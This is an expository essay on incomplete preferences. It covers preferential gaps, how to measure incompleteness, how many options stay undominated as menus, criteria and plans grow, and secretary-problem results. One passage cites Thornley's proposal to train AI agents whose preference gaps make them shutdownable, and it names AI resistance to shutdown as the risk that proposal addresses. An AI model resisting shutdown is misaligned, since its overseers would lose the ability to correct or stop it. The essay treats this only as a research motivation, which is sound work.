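# How much preference incompleteness is compatible with decisive action in large option spaces

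## What gaps in preference are and how to measure them

Preferences are incomplete when they leave some pairs of options unranked, meaning the agent neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good. The standard theory of rational choice in economics and philosophy rules out such pairs with the completeness axiom, which has had doubters from the start. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2020) quote John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory, conceding that allowing unranked pairs might be more realistic. In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann went further and found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality.

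A person may leave two options unranked because of missing information, a difference too small to perceive, or attributes that are hard to compare (Nishimura and Ok, *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, 2023). If a committee or a family counts one option as better than another only when no member objects, it leaves the pair unranked whenever its members disagree.

If an agent has only two options and does not rank them, it could choose either. If it faces a thousand options, plans of a hundred steps, or uncertain outcomes, incomplete preferences might rule out almost none of its options, and it could then hardly pursue a goal. Whether this happens depends on the kind of incompleteness and on how one measures it.

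### The small-improvement test

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, infers preferences from behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. Thornley gives the example of a customer at an ice-cream shop who sometimes chooses pistachio and sometimes mint. When the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, the customer still sometimes chooses each. When the pistachio sells out, the customer always chooses mint chocolate chip over plain mint. So the customer prefers mint chocolate chip to mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them.

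This is different from indifference. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley compares two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. If a bill were added to either envelope, anyone would take that one. An agent is indifferent between two options when it has no preference between them and any improvement or worsening of either would give it one. (An improvement of an option is anything the agent prefers to it, and a worsening is anything to which the agent prefers it.) The agent has a preferential gap when its lack of preference survives some improvement or worsening of either option. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint, but the customer still has no preference between it and pistachio, so the customer has a gap between mint and pistachio. Incomplete preferences are preferences with at least one gap.

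Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, a name Ruth Chang gave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the version for preferences to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and to a 1958 paper in which Duncan Luce credited the idea to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known case, from Joseph Raz, a person is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one.

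No single utility function fits the ice-cream customer. A utility function *u* assigns each option a number, and it fits an agent who always prefers the option with the higher number. The customer has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, so *u* would have to give all three the same number. But the customer prefers mint chocolate chip to mint, which requires *u*(mint chocolate chip) > *u*(mint).

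Two utility functions are enough to create a gap in preference. Suppose a customer scores ice cream flavours on richness and freshness. Pistachio scores 5 for richness and 1 for freshness, mint chocolate chip scores 2 and 4, and mint scores 1 and 4. The customer prefers one flavour to another exactly when it scores no lower on either measure and higher on at least one. She therefore prefers mint chocolate chip to mint, because it is richer and equally fresh. Pistachio is richer but less fresh than both mints, so there is a gap between it and each of them. Preferences of this form are called unanimity preferences. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, treats them as a natural source of incompleteness, because people who find several utility functions reasonable reach no overall judgement where the functions conflict.

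Unanimity preferences are easy to calculate with, but counting every conflict between objectives as a gap can overstate how many gaps an agent has. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) compares preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake. Each option does better on some objective, but nobody has trouble ranking them. Most people can weigh some objectives against others, at least roughly, and a unanimity model leaves this out.

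A completion is a complete ranking that keeps all the agent's existing preferences and fills the gaps. The customer's only preference is for mint chocolate chip over mint, so pistachio can go above both, below both, between them, or level with either one, which makes five completions. Szpilrajn's theorem, which Nishimura and Ok (2018) draw on in *Preference Structures*, guarantees at least one completion for any transitive preferences, however many gaps they have.

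Some philosophers deny that such trios reveal anything new about value. Some of them say that one flavour is better and the customer has not found out which. Others say that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so no fact settles the borderline cases. Chang holds that the options do compare, by a fourth relation called parity, which is distinct from better, worse and equal. This dispute matters less than it might seem for counting open choices, because the customer has a gap on Thornley's behavioural definition whichever view is right. But ignorance still matters in practice. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, separates tentative incompleteness, which more information or reflection might remove, from assertive incompleteness, which remains when reasoning has gone as far as it can. An agent with tentative gaps has a reason to keep looking before it picks.

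A customer who chooses pistachio once may prefer it, may be indifferent, or may have a preference gap, and that choice alone doesn't show which. *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* argues that the difference between indifference and a gap appears in sequences of trades. An agent that only swaps options it is indifferent between never ends up worse off. But a customer may prefer mint chocolate chip to plain mint and have a gap between each of these and pistachio. If they swap mint chocolate chip for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, they end up with something worse than their first cone. Philosophers dispute whether a sensible agent would ever make both swaps.

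### Common gaps and deep gaps

Discussions of incompleteness often fail to distinguish the number of gaps an agent has from their depth. Gaps are scattered if they lie between few pairs of options and pervasive if they lie between most. The depth of a gap is the size of the change needed to close it. Thornley's customer would have taken the pistachio every time if the shop had put raisins in the mint. A gap like this, which closes once one option improves or worsens enough, is local. A global gap never closes, no matter how either option changes. Thornley takes this distinction from the philosopher Ralf Bader.

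Frequency and depth vary independently. Suppose the shop sells thirty flavours and the customer ranks every pair except pistachio against each of the two mints. That makes two gaps in 435 pairs, and adding raisins would close them, so the gaps are scattered and local. Gaps can also be scattered and global, though this is stranger. Raz describes people for whom companionship and money are not comparable. Suppose such a person considers 99 different sums of money and one month with a spouse, and no sum, however large, would lead them to rank it against the month. The person ranks all the sums against one another but none against the month, which gives 99 gaps in 4,950 pairs, or two per cent.

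Pervasive local gaps arise easily when an agent has many criteria. A flat-hunter with ten unrelated criteria might prefer one flat to another only if it is better on all ten. For two flats drawn at random, the chance that one is better on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, about one in 500, so almost every pair is a gap. Any of these gaps would close if one flat became better on every criterion where it is now worse. As a safeguard against AI systems that resist shutdown, Thornley proposes training agents whose gaps are both pervasive and global. These agents have preferences between possible lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. With ten possible lengths and ten lives of each length, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs of lives are gaps.

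If all of an agent's gaps are global, its options fall into comparability classes, sets whose members all compare with one another and with nothing outside the set. Suppose that A compares with B, and B with C, but there is a gap between A and C. The agent can't be indifferent between B and C, because then A would compare with C just as it does with B. So the agent prefers one to the other, and replacing C with B is an improvement or a worsening that closes the gap, because B compares with A. The gap is therefore local, which contradicts the assumption that all gaps are global. If gaps can be local, two options can each compare with a third but not with each other. For example, pistachio and plain mint each compare with raisin mint, but the agent has no ranking between them.

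Local gaps also have a size. Karni and Vierø, who found that decision theory had no way to compare how incomplete two agents' preferences are, measure the size of a gap in money. Suppose an agent prefers a gamble with a half chance of $100 to any sure payment below $35, prefers any sure payment above $48 to the gamble, and cannot rank the gamble against any payment in between. The gap is then $13 wide. For uncertainty about an event, Karni and Vierø measure the width in probabilities, as the range of odds that the agent cannot rank against a bet on the event. Their model assumes that more money is always better, so a sure payment above the top prize always beats the gamble. Every gap the model measures in money is therefore local, whereas a global gap has no finite width.

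### Choosing with gaps

An agent with complete preferences can look for the best option on its menu, the set of options available in one choice, but an agent with gaps may not have a best option. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other on the menu, and maximal if no other is better. When the shop has all three flavours, pistachio and mint chocolate chip are both maximal, but neither is optimal because the customer does not rank them against each other. Plain mint is neither optimal nor maximal, because the customer prefers mint chocolate chip.

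Maximality, the basic rule for choosing when preferences have gaps, allows an agent to choose any option that is undominated, meaning that the agent prefers no other option on the menu to it. If preferences are transitive, every finite menu has at least one undominated option. Suppose the agent starts with any option and keeps moving to one it prefers. Transitivity prevents it from returning to an earlier option, so on a finite menu the moves must end, and they can end only at an undominated option.

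In Sen's example, Ashraf, who opposes a terrorist group, can prevent only one of two attacks: the razing of the ancient city of Nineveh, with no deaths, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf has thought it through and cannot rank the two. But Ashraf can rank the destruction of all of Iraq, and many other possibilities, as worse than both. If every other option on the menu is worse than these two, the gap in preference leaves only two choices open, however many options the menu has.

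Maximality conflicts with the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls optimization, which requires a comparison to support each choice. On that view, an agent has no justified choice between unranked options, so justified choices become rarer as gaps spread. Chang's view is similar, except that parity also counts as a supporting comparison. Sen replies with the example of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, even though either was better than starving. This is a convincing argument against refusing to choose, but it leaves open how much an agent can lose by choosing arbitrarily, since both haystacks were good.

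An agent still needs a rule for choosing among undominated options. One rule is to choose at random, which Thornley's definition of a lack of preference builds in. Another is to keep the status quo unless the agent prefers the alternative, but Thornley objects that some menus have no obvious status quo. An agent can also consult a fixed ranking, though some rankings lead it to choose in a cycle. Suppose the customer prefers mint chocolate chip to mint and, only where preferences run out, consults a list that ranks mint first, pistachio second and mint chocolate chip third. The customer then takes mint over pistachio, pistachio over mint chocolate chip, and mint chocolate chip over mint. A list that is a completion prevents this cycle because it ranks mint chocolate chip above mint. *Preference Structures* rules out the cycle with a similar condition, under which anyone who takes pistachio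 over mint chocolate chip, and surely prefers mint chocolate chip to mint, must also take pistachio over mint.

An agent that breaks every tie using the same completion of its preferences, where that completion has no ties, chooses exactly as an agent with complete preferences would. If it instead breaks ties at random or by keeping the status quo, the gaps remain visible in its behaviour. Wang observes that an arbitrary pick seems fine between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but unfitting for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with a mother who needed care. The two choices may have the same preference structure but differ in what is at stake, which counting gaps doesn't measure.

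### Three measures

The simplest measure of incompleteness is the fraction of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in a set of *n* options that are incomparable, or gaps. Karni and Vierø also offer a comparison that doesn't require counting. One agent's preferences are more incomplete than another's if they have all the same gaps and some further ones. Agents with different gaps often can't be ranked this way, so the relation "more incomplete than" is itself incomplete.

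A second measure is the number of undominated options in a single menu, along with their share of that menu. Both figures are useful because an agent with ten undominated options out of ten is very different from one with ten out of a million.

The third measure is the loss from an arbitrary pick. It requires a completion with numerical values, which give distances between options as well as an order. The loss is the difference in value between the best option on the menu and the undominated option that the agent picks, and it can be measured as the largest possible loss or as the average over random picks. In any completion, at least one best option is undominated, because any option that the agent disprefers to another also ranks below it in the completion. Maximality therefore never rules out every best option, and any loss comes from how the agent picks among the undominated options.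 The size of the loss depends on the completion, which might represent the agent's own later verdict or the interests of someone for whom it acts.

An example with three customers choosing among pistachio, mint and vanilla shows how far these measures can diverge. Each customer later tastes all three flavours carefully and gives them scores out of ten that are consistent with the preferences they already had.

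| Customer | Preferences beforehand | Unranked pairs | Undominated flavours | Later scores (pistachio, mint, vanilla) | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pistachio over mint and over vanilla | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 10, 4, 1 | 0 |
| Ben | Pistachio and mint, each over vanilla | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 10, 2, 0 | 8 |
| Chloe | None | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 10, 9.5, 9 | 1 |

Ana and Ben each have one gap. Ana's is between flavours that Ana wouldn't choose anyway, so it doesn't affect the choice, while Ben's is between the top flavours and leaves the choice between them open. Chloe has a gap between every pair of flavours and could pick any of them, but risks losing only one point, compared with eight for Ben.

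Nishimura and Ok argue on similar grounds against measuring the distance between two agents by counting the pairs on which they disagree. In their example, an agent strictly ranks five options. Swapping the top two changes the agent's choice on eight menus, those that contain both, while swapping the bottom two changes it on only one. Counting pairwise disagreements treats the two swaps alike. The same reasoning applies to gaps. If the ranking between the top two options is missing, the choice is open on eight of the 31 possible menus, compared with only one if the ranking between the bottom two is missing.

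Nishimura and Ok therefore compare two preferences by counting, across every menu, the options that one leaves undominated and the other doesn't. They suggest measuring indecisiveness by the distance to the nearest complete ranking. An agent with no preferences is at distance zero, because an agent indifferent among all its options leaves the same ones undominated. Thornley's ice-cream customer, who has one preference, is at distance one. The nearest complete ranking ties pistachio with mint chocolate chip above plain mint, and differs from the customer's preferences only on the menu of pistachio and plain mint. So the distance measures how well a complete ranking could imitate the agent. Measuring how much the agent's preferences leave open requires counting the undominated options themselves.

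A longer menu, a longer plan or a wider range of outcomes may raise one of the three measures without changing the others. The question is which measures grow as menus, plans and the range of outcomes grow, and which ones an agent's competence depends on.

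## How many options stay open as the menu grows

An agent with gaps in its preferences may choose any undominated option. How many undominated options a menu contains, and whether that number grows with the menu, depends on what causes the gaps. For example, three agents might each choose among *n* options. The first cannot rank options of nearly equal value. The second sorts options into classes and never compares options from different classes. The third prefers one option to another only when several criteria agree that it is better.

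### Values too close to rank

Suppose each flat on the market has a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a flat-hunter can rank two flats only if their values differ by at least a threshold *t*. With *t* = 0.01, about 2 per cent of pairs are gaps, which the flat-hunter can't rank. All of these gaps are shallow, because raising the better flat's value by 0.01 would let the flat-hunter rank the pair.

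The choice is undetermined when the values of the two best flats differ by less than *t*. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap between the top two has the same distribution as the lowest value. The lowest value exceeds *t* only if all *n* values do, which has probability (1 − *t*)ⁿ, so the chance of an undetermined choice is 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ. For *t* = 0.01, this chance is 10 per cent with ten flats, 63 per cent with a hundred and 99.996 per cent with a thousand. The average number of undominated flats is close to 1 + *nt*, or 11 in a menu of a thousand and about 10,000 in a menu of a million.

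A very small share of preference gaps leaves nearly every choice open, but this hardly matters because every undominated flat is within 0.01 of the best one. An arbitrary pick among them loses at most 0.01, however long the list gets, and about half that on average.

The near-certainty of an open choice depends on values being spread evenly up to a maximum, so that larger menus have more flats close to it. If values instead follow an exponential distribution with the same mean of 0.5, there is no maximum, and high values get rarer at a constant rate. The best flat's lead over the runner-up then has the same distribution in a menu of ten as in a menu of a million, and the chance of an undetermined choice stays at 2 per cent. When a few options stand out, as they often do among job applicants or investments, a small threshold may almost never affect the choice.

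### Classes that never compare

If all of an agent's preference gaps are global and a menu contains options from *k* of the agent's comparability classes, the best option from each of those classes is undominated, and every other option is worse than the best one in its class. If there are no ties, exactly *k* options stay open, whether the menu has a hundred options or a million.

An agent whose thousand options fall into ten equal classes leaves 90 per cent of pairs unranked and has ten options left. The flat-hunter with the threshold left only 2 per cent of pairs unranked but had eleven options left. The share of unranked pairs is evidently a poor guide to how many options stay open.

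The number of options left open is also a poor guide to the loss. Suppose the completion used to judge the agent's choice assigns all thousand options random values between 0 and 1. The best option in each class of a hundred then has a value of about 0.99 and the best overall about 0.999, so an arbitrary pick among the ten undominated options loses almost nothing. But another completion might rank every member of one class above every member of the other nine. An agent picking at random among its undominated options would then have a nine in ten chance of choosing something worse than every option in the best class. Since the gaps are global, the agent's own preferences give no reason to reject this second completion. Unlike the threshold, separate classes therefore put no limit on the loss.

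The number of open options stays at *k* only if new options belong to existing classes. Thornley's proposal would produce an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths. Such an agent keeps one option open for each length on the menu, so the number of open options grows with the number of lengths.

### Criteria that must all agree

Suppose an agent with unanimity preferences has *d* criteria, each of which ranks the options in an independent random order without ties. The share of pairs that are comparable is then 2^(1 − *d*), which is half with two criteria, a quarter with three and, as calculated earlier, about one in 500 with ten.

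Let *M*(*n*, *d*) be the expected number of undominated options. With a single criterion there is one best option, so *M*(*n*, 1) = 1. For more criteria, list the options from best to worst on the last criterion. Only options higher on this list can dominate the one in place *k*, and they do so if they also beat it on the other *d* − 1 criteria. The option in place *k* therefore survives exactly when it is undominated among the top *k* on those *d* − 1 criteria. The top *k* contain on average *M*(*k*, *d* − 1) such options, and the one in place *k* is as likely as any other to be among them, so it survives with probability *M*(*k*, *d* − 1)/*k*. Adding up over all places gives

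*M*(*n*, *d*) = *M*(1, *d* − 1)/1 + *M*(2, *d* − 1)/2 + … + *M*(*n*, *d* − 1)/*n*.

*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) lists this recurrence among the well-known exact formulas. With two criteria it reduces to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is about 7.5 for a thousand options. The table gives further values. Its last column averages each option's scores over all criteria, assuming that scores on each criterion are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

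| Criteria | Comparable pairs | Undominated out of 1,000 | Undominated out of 1,000,000 | Average score of undominated options (menu of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 | 14.4 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 25% | 28.8 | 104 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 76.5 | 509 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 401 | 14,100 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 765 | 103,300 | 0.53 |

With three criteria, lengthening the menu from a thousand options to a million raises the number of undominated options from 29 to 104, while their share falls from about 3 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. For a fixed number of criteria and a long menu, the number approaches (ln *n*)^(*d* − 1)/(*d* − 1)!, where ln is the natural logarithm. Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011), in *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, trace this result to the 1960s. The formula gives too low a number for menus of ordinary length, such as 24 instead of 29 for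 three criteria and a thousand options, so the recurrence is safer for those menus.

### When nearly everything is undominated

The growth looks manageable with three criteria and unmanageable with ten. The difference depends on how the number of criteria, *d*, compares with ln *n*, which is 6.9 for a thousand options and 13.8 for a million.

The chance that a random rival dominates an option, meaning that it beats the option on every criterion, is a product of *d* numbers, one for each criterion. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its natural logarithm averages −1 and the logarithm of the product averages −*d*. A random rival therefore dominates a typical option with a probability of about e^(−*d*), and the expected number of dominating rivals among *n* is about *n* × e^(−*d*). This number falls below one when *d* exceeds ln *n*.

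Jacobovic and Zuk prove the result in the limit of long menus. If the number of criteria *d* stays below a fixed fraction of ln *n*, such as nine tenths, the chance that a given option is undominated tends to zero. If it stays above a fixed multiple, such as eleven tenths, the chance tends to one. On any real menu, the change is gradual. An approximation by Hwang, which Jacobovic and Zuk restate, gives the undominated share near the threshold as Φ((*d* − ln *n*)/√(ln *n*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The width of the transition therefore depends on √(ln *n*), which is 2.6 for a thousand options. The exact share for that menu rises from 3 per cent at three criteria to 77 per cent at ten. The approximation is rough at this size, giving 51 per cent at seven criteria when the exact figure is 40.

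An option that does badly on every criterion is much easier to dominate than a typical one, so a few options are still dominated when the number of criteria is well above ln *n*. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026), Ilienko and Jin show that these disappear too at (2/ln 2) × ln *n* criteria, or about 2.9 ln *n*. For a thousand options, that is 20 criteria. There are 999,000 ways to pick an option and a rival from such a menu, and the rival dominates with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so the expected number of dominations is just under one. Ilienko and Jin show that the number of dominated options follows a Poisson distribution in this range, so about 39 per cent of such menus contain no dominated option.

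Past the threshold, maximality barely improves the choice. The last column of the table shows the effect on quality. The *k*th best option on a criterion has an average score of 1 − *k*/(*n* + 1) on that criterion, and weighting these scores by the survival probabilities from the recurrence gives the average for undominated options. With two criteria, an undominated option scores 0.87 on average, against 0.98 for the best option on the menu and 0.50 for an option drawn at random. With ten criteria, the best option scores about 0.78 and an undominated one 0.53, so excluding 235 options out of a thousand gains the agent only 0.03 over a random draw.

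A longer menu helps a little, since it raises ln *n*. With ten criteria and a million options, undominated options average 0.63.

These figures judge the agent by a completion that weighs all criteria equally. An agent that expects its final verdict to be a weighted sum, but doesn't know the weights, can narrow its choice somewhat. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that, with two independent criteria and a long menu, only between a half and five sixths of the undominated options are best under at least one linear weighting. In its experiments, the share was close to 0.7. That share would cut the 14 undominated options in a menu of a million to about ten, but it wouldn't change how the number grows with the menu.

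Coarse scores have a larger effect. Suppose ten criteria are each pass or fail, and half of all options pass any given one. About one option in a thousand passes all ten, so a menu of a million contains roughly a thousand of these, and they dominate everything else. The agent still has many options left, but their scores are identical, so it is indifferent among them and loses nothing by picking arbitrarily. Jacobovic and Zuk find that such pass-or-fail criteria also raise the threshold. A given option is likely to have no rival that matches or beats it on every criterion only when the number of criteria, *d*, exceeds about 2.9 ln *n*, which is 20 criteria for a thousand options instead of seven.

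### Criteria that move together or apart

Independence is the assumption that real criteria are most likely to violate. A flat with good light often has a good view, and a well-built one tends to be both warm and quiet. *The Pareto Secretary Problem* (Cristi, Kong and Zhang, 2026) gives the probability that two normally distributed criteria with correlation *r* disagree about a random pair of options as arccos(*r*)/π. The share of comparable pairs is therefore 1 − arccos(*r*)/π, which is 50 per cent at *r* = 0, 67 per cent at 0.5, 86 per cent at 0.9 and 95 per cent at 0.99.

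Even a moderate correlation has a large effect when there are many criteria. Suppose ten criteria all correlate with one another at 0.5, as they would if each were an equal mixture of one shared component and one of its own. The probability that all ten favour the same option is then 2/(*d* + 1), or 18 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for ten independent criteria.

Correlation slows the growth of the undominated set without changing its form. For two normal criteria, Cristi and colleagues show that the expected number of undominated options grows like *a* × ln *n*, where

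*a* = 1 − *r* arccos(*r*)/√(1 − *r*²).

The constant *a* is 1 for independent criteria, 0.40 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.07 at *r* = 0.9. In the long run, making the menu ten times longer adds 2.3 undominated options when the criteria are independent and 0.16 when they correlate at 0.9. With *d* correlated criteria, the growth is still of order (ln *n*)^(*d* − 1), again with a smaller constant. For an agent with a menu of ordinary length, the constant matters much more than the order of growth. In numerical tests, *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck* (2022) finds the logarithmic pattern for independent criteria even on fairly short menus, and also for correlated normal criteria.

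Rough trade-offs work the same way as correlation, and they also answer Wang's objection that unanimity leaves them out. Suppose the ice-cream customer scores flavours on richness and freshness, and the two scores are independent and normal with equal spread. The customer is sure that richness matters between half and twice as much as freshness, and prefers one flavour to another when every weighting in that range agrees. Only the two extreme weightings need checking, and the totals they produce correlate at 0.8. The customer can therefore rank 80 per cent of pairs instead of 50 per cent, and the constant *a* falls from 1 to 0.14. This is probably the main reason people with many criteria can still choose a flat.

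Counting criteria can also exaggerate how many independent considerations an agent has. Cristi and colleagues show that if ten criteria are all different combinations of two underlying attributes, the growth in the number of undominated options depends on the two attributes and not on the ten criteria, provided that some change in the attributes would improve every criterion at once. If no such change exists, many more options can remain undominated. Suppose a couple both want a low rent, but one of them likes busy streets exactly as much as the other likes quiet ones. If two flats differ at all in noise, each is better on one partner's noise criterion, so with continuous scores every flat is undominated, however long the list.

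Direct opposition like this is extreme, but milder conflict is common. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) gives the example of travellers looking for a hotel that is both cheap and close to the beach, two aims that generally conflict because hotels near the beach can charge more. A simple model of such conflict spreads the options evenly over a triangle, below a line along which any gain on one criterion means an equal loss on the other. The number of undominated options then grows like √*n*, rather than like ln *n* as it does with independent criteria. A menu of a thousand has about 55 undominated options and a menu of a million about 1,770, compared with 7.5 and 14 for independent criteria. With *d* criteria, the number grows like *n*^(1 − 1/*d*). Hwang and colleagues note that almost everything becomes undominated once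 *d* exceeds roughly ln *n*/ln ln *n*. With five criteria and a million options, about a quarter of the menu is undominated in this model, compared with 0.2 per cent if the criteria are independent.

Markets may push menus towards the conflicting pattern. A hotel that is both expensive and remote has to cut its price or close, which removes dominated options before any traveller sees them. A traveller choosing among the remaining hotels may face more undominated options than the independent model predicts.

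The pattern is similar for options made of many interacting parts. *Local Optimal Sets and Bounded Archiving on Multi-objective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2014) measured the sets of mutually undominated solutions at which a local search stops. These sets grew exponentially with the number of objectives, and also as the correlation between objectives fell.

Cristi and colleagues also construct a case in which gaps are frequent but almost none of them affect the choice. Options come in grades, with higher grades rarer, and any option in a higher grade beats any option in a lower one on every criterion. Within a grade, the criteria are independent. With ten criteria, about 29 per cent of all pairs are gaps. In a menu of a thousand, the highest grade present contains a single option at least 99.6 per cent of the time, and that option beats all the others on every criterion. The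 flat-hunter with a threshold had far fewer gaps than in this case but almost never had a determined choice, because there were always gaps among the best flats.

### Deciding by most of the criteria

If requiring unanimity leaves too many options open, an agent might settle for near-unanimity, preferring an option that is at least as good on four criteria out of five and strictly better on one of those four. Database researchers introduced this weaker requirement for the same reason, and Hwang and colleagues study it. It eliminates too many options, since for any fixed number of criteria, the expected number of unbeaten options tends to zero as the menu grows.

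The trouble is that the relaxed preference runs in cycles. Hwang and colleagues give an example with five options, ranked from 1 (best) to 3 on five criteria:

- A: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3
- B: 3, 1, 2, 2, 3
- C: 3, 3, 1, 2, 2
- D: 2, 3, 3, 1, 2
- E: 2, 2, 3, 3, 1

B is at least as good as A on every criterion but the first, and better on two of them, so B beats A under the four-out-of-five rule. In the same way C beats B, D beats C, E beats D, and A beats E, so the rule leaves no option open. All five stay open under unanimity. Rough trade-offs avoid this problem, because an agent that requires every weighting in a range to agree still has transitive preferences.

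### The typical partial ranking

All the agents so far have gaps in their rankings for a recognisable reason. If nothing is known about a partial ranking's origin, we can count every possible partial ranking of *n* options and see what most of them look like. Daniel Kleitman and Bruce Rothschild worked this out for large *n*. As *Zero-one laws for provability logic* (2021) summarises their theorem, almost all partial rankings have just three layers. The top and bottom layers each hold about a quarter of the options, and the middle layer holds the rest. Each option in the top or bottom layer is directly related to about half of the options in the middle layer.

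In a typical partial ranking, about a quarter of the options are therefore undominated, which is 250 in a menu of a thousand and 250,000 in a menu of a million. This share holds steady as the menu grows, whereas under any fixed number of independent criteria it falls. A shortage of comparisons does not explain the difference. *Onset of the Asymptotic Regime for Finite Orders* (2015) reports that 3/8 of pairs are comparable in such rankings. Three independent criteria rank only a quarter of pairs, yet they leave 29 options in a thousand undominated.

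An arbitrary pick from the top layer is still much better than a random draw from the whole menu. A top-layer option beats about half of the middle layer and, through those options, nearly all of the bottom layer. Together these make up about half the menu, and every completion ranks the pick above them.

The theorem describes most possible rankings when each counts equally, so it doesn't predict what real agents' preferences look like. In a three-layer ranking of a million flats, no chain of preferences includes more than three flats. A person who cares about rent has far longer chains, because they prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical flats. The theorem does show that transitivity alone narrows a choice very little. In the other models, the narrowing comes from the values or criteria behind the preferences.

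### Options that arrive one at a time

Flats and job applicants often turn up one by one, and an agent that lets one go may not get another chance at it. The secretary problem is a mathematical model of this situation. An employer interviews *n* applicants in random order, can rank those seen so far, and must accept or reject each on the spot. When *n* is large, the strategy most likely to secure the best applicant is to reject roughly the first 37 per cent (1/e) and then take the first applicant who beats all of them. Its probability of success is also about 37 per cent.

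Freij and Wästlund (2010) prove in *Partially ordered secretaries* that gaps do not make this harder, even though the employer often cannot tell whether a new applicant improves on the earlier ones. Their strategy picks an undominated applicant with probability at least 1/e under any partial ranking. Earlier strategies had guaranteed 1/8 and then 1/4.

The employer gives every applicant a random number on arrival. After each arrival, the employer runs a search that starts with the lowest-numbered applicant seen so far and repeatedly moves to the lowest-numbered applicant who is better than the current one, until nobody is better. After the first 1/e of the interview period, the employer hires the first newcomer at whom the search ends. If the ranking is complete, the search always ends at the best applicant so far, so the strategy is the classical one. If the ranking is partial, the search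 selects one of several undominated applicants. The proof uses the fact that the search ends at the *k*th arrival with probability 1/*k* under every partial ranking, as it does under a complete one.

More gaps in the preference ordering can make success easier. Garrod and Morris (2011), in *The secretary problem on an unknown poset*, show that with *k* comparability classes, the employer can pick the best member of some class with probability at least (1/*k*)^(1/(*k* − 1)). This minimum is 50 per cent for two classes, 77 per cent for ten and 95 per cent for a hundred, and no strategy can guarantee more. Ramsey, Kuchta and colleagues (2026), in *On a Secretary Problem with Two Equal-Sized Pools of Candidates*, fully work out the best strategy for two classes of equal size. It succeeds 54.6 per cent of the time with ten applicants in each class and 50.05 per cent with a thousand in each. When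 equal numbers from both classes have appeared, the employer should start accepting once just over half of each class has been seen.

Under unanimity preferences, the chance of success improves as the list gets longer. Cristi and colleagues prove that it tends to one for any fixed number of criteria from two upwards, if the criteria are independent, or if they are normal and none is an exact combination of the others. If *M* is the expected number of undominated applicants, the chance of failure under the best strategy approaches 2/(*M* ln *M*). For the 29 undominated applicants in a thousand with three criteria, this comes to about 2 per cent, although the formula is exact only in the limit. The employer can do this well knowing only how applicants rank on each criterion. Some kinds of dependence between criteria keep the chance of success from tending to one. In the example with grades,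 where the top applicant is nearly always the only undominated one, it tends to 58 per cent even for an employer who sees exact scores and knows their distribution, the same as an employer with that information and complete preferences could achieve.

Success in these results means picking an undominated applicant, which becomes easier partly because being undominated becomes a weaker standard. With ten independent criteria and a thousand applicants, an employer who hires the first person to arrive can expect only average quality, yet succeeds 77 per cent of the time. Cristi and colleagues point out that an agent may later strongly prefer some of the options that counted as successes to others, and suggest that an agent expecting this might keep several candidates in reserve. They leave open how many it would need and how close the best of them would come to the best on the whole menu.

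## Longer plans and endless futures

The options so far have been single things, such as flats and job applicants. An agent may also have to choose between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as careers or journeys. Longer trajectories can differ at more points. Whether this creates more gaps in the agent's preferences depends on whether it lets a gain at one time make up for a loss at another.

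### Adding up or comparing step by step

Suppose a graduate compares career plans that all last *T* years and scores each year for income and free time. The scores are random and independent across years, plans and criteria, with the same distribution every year. The graduate adds up each criterion over the *T* years and prefers one plan to another only if both totals are higher. Because the totals are also independent, the share of comparable pairs is the same as for single options, for any *T*. That share is a half with two criteria and 2^(1 − *d*) with *d* criteria.

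If income and free time are correlated, the chance that two plans are comparable may change with *T* at first, but it settles to a constant. By the central limit theorem, the differences between the plans' totals approach a joint normal distribution, so the correlation formula from the previous section gives the limiting chance. This can be far from the one-year figure. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, one plan leads by 1 on both criteria, and in the tenth, one plan leads by 10 on income and trails by 10 on free time. A coin toss each year decides which plan has the lead in income. Two one-year plans are comparable 90 per cent of the time. But the correlation between the differences is −0.83, so long plans are comparable only 19 per cent of the time, because the rare large conflicts outweigh the frequent small agreements.

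Longer plans also have wider gaps between their totals. The typical gap grows like √*T*, so when plans are four times as long, it is twice as wide in total but half as wide per year.

Now suppose the graduate cares only about income, but prefers one plan to another only if it pays at least as much in every year. Each year is then a separate criterion, so the chance that two *T*-year plans are comparable is 2^(1 − *T*). That is a half for two years, 1 in 512 for ten and about 1 in 550 billion for forty. Each further year halves the chance because a good year can no longer make up for a bad one, as it could when the graduate added up the years.

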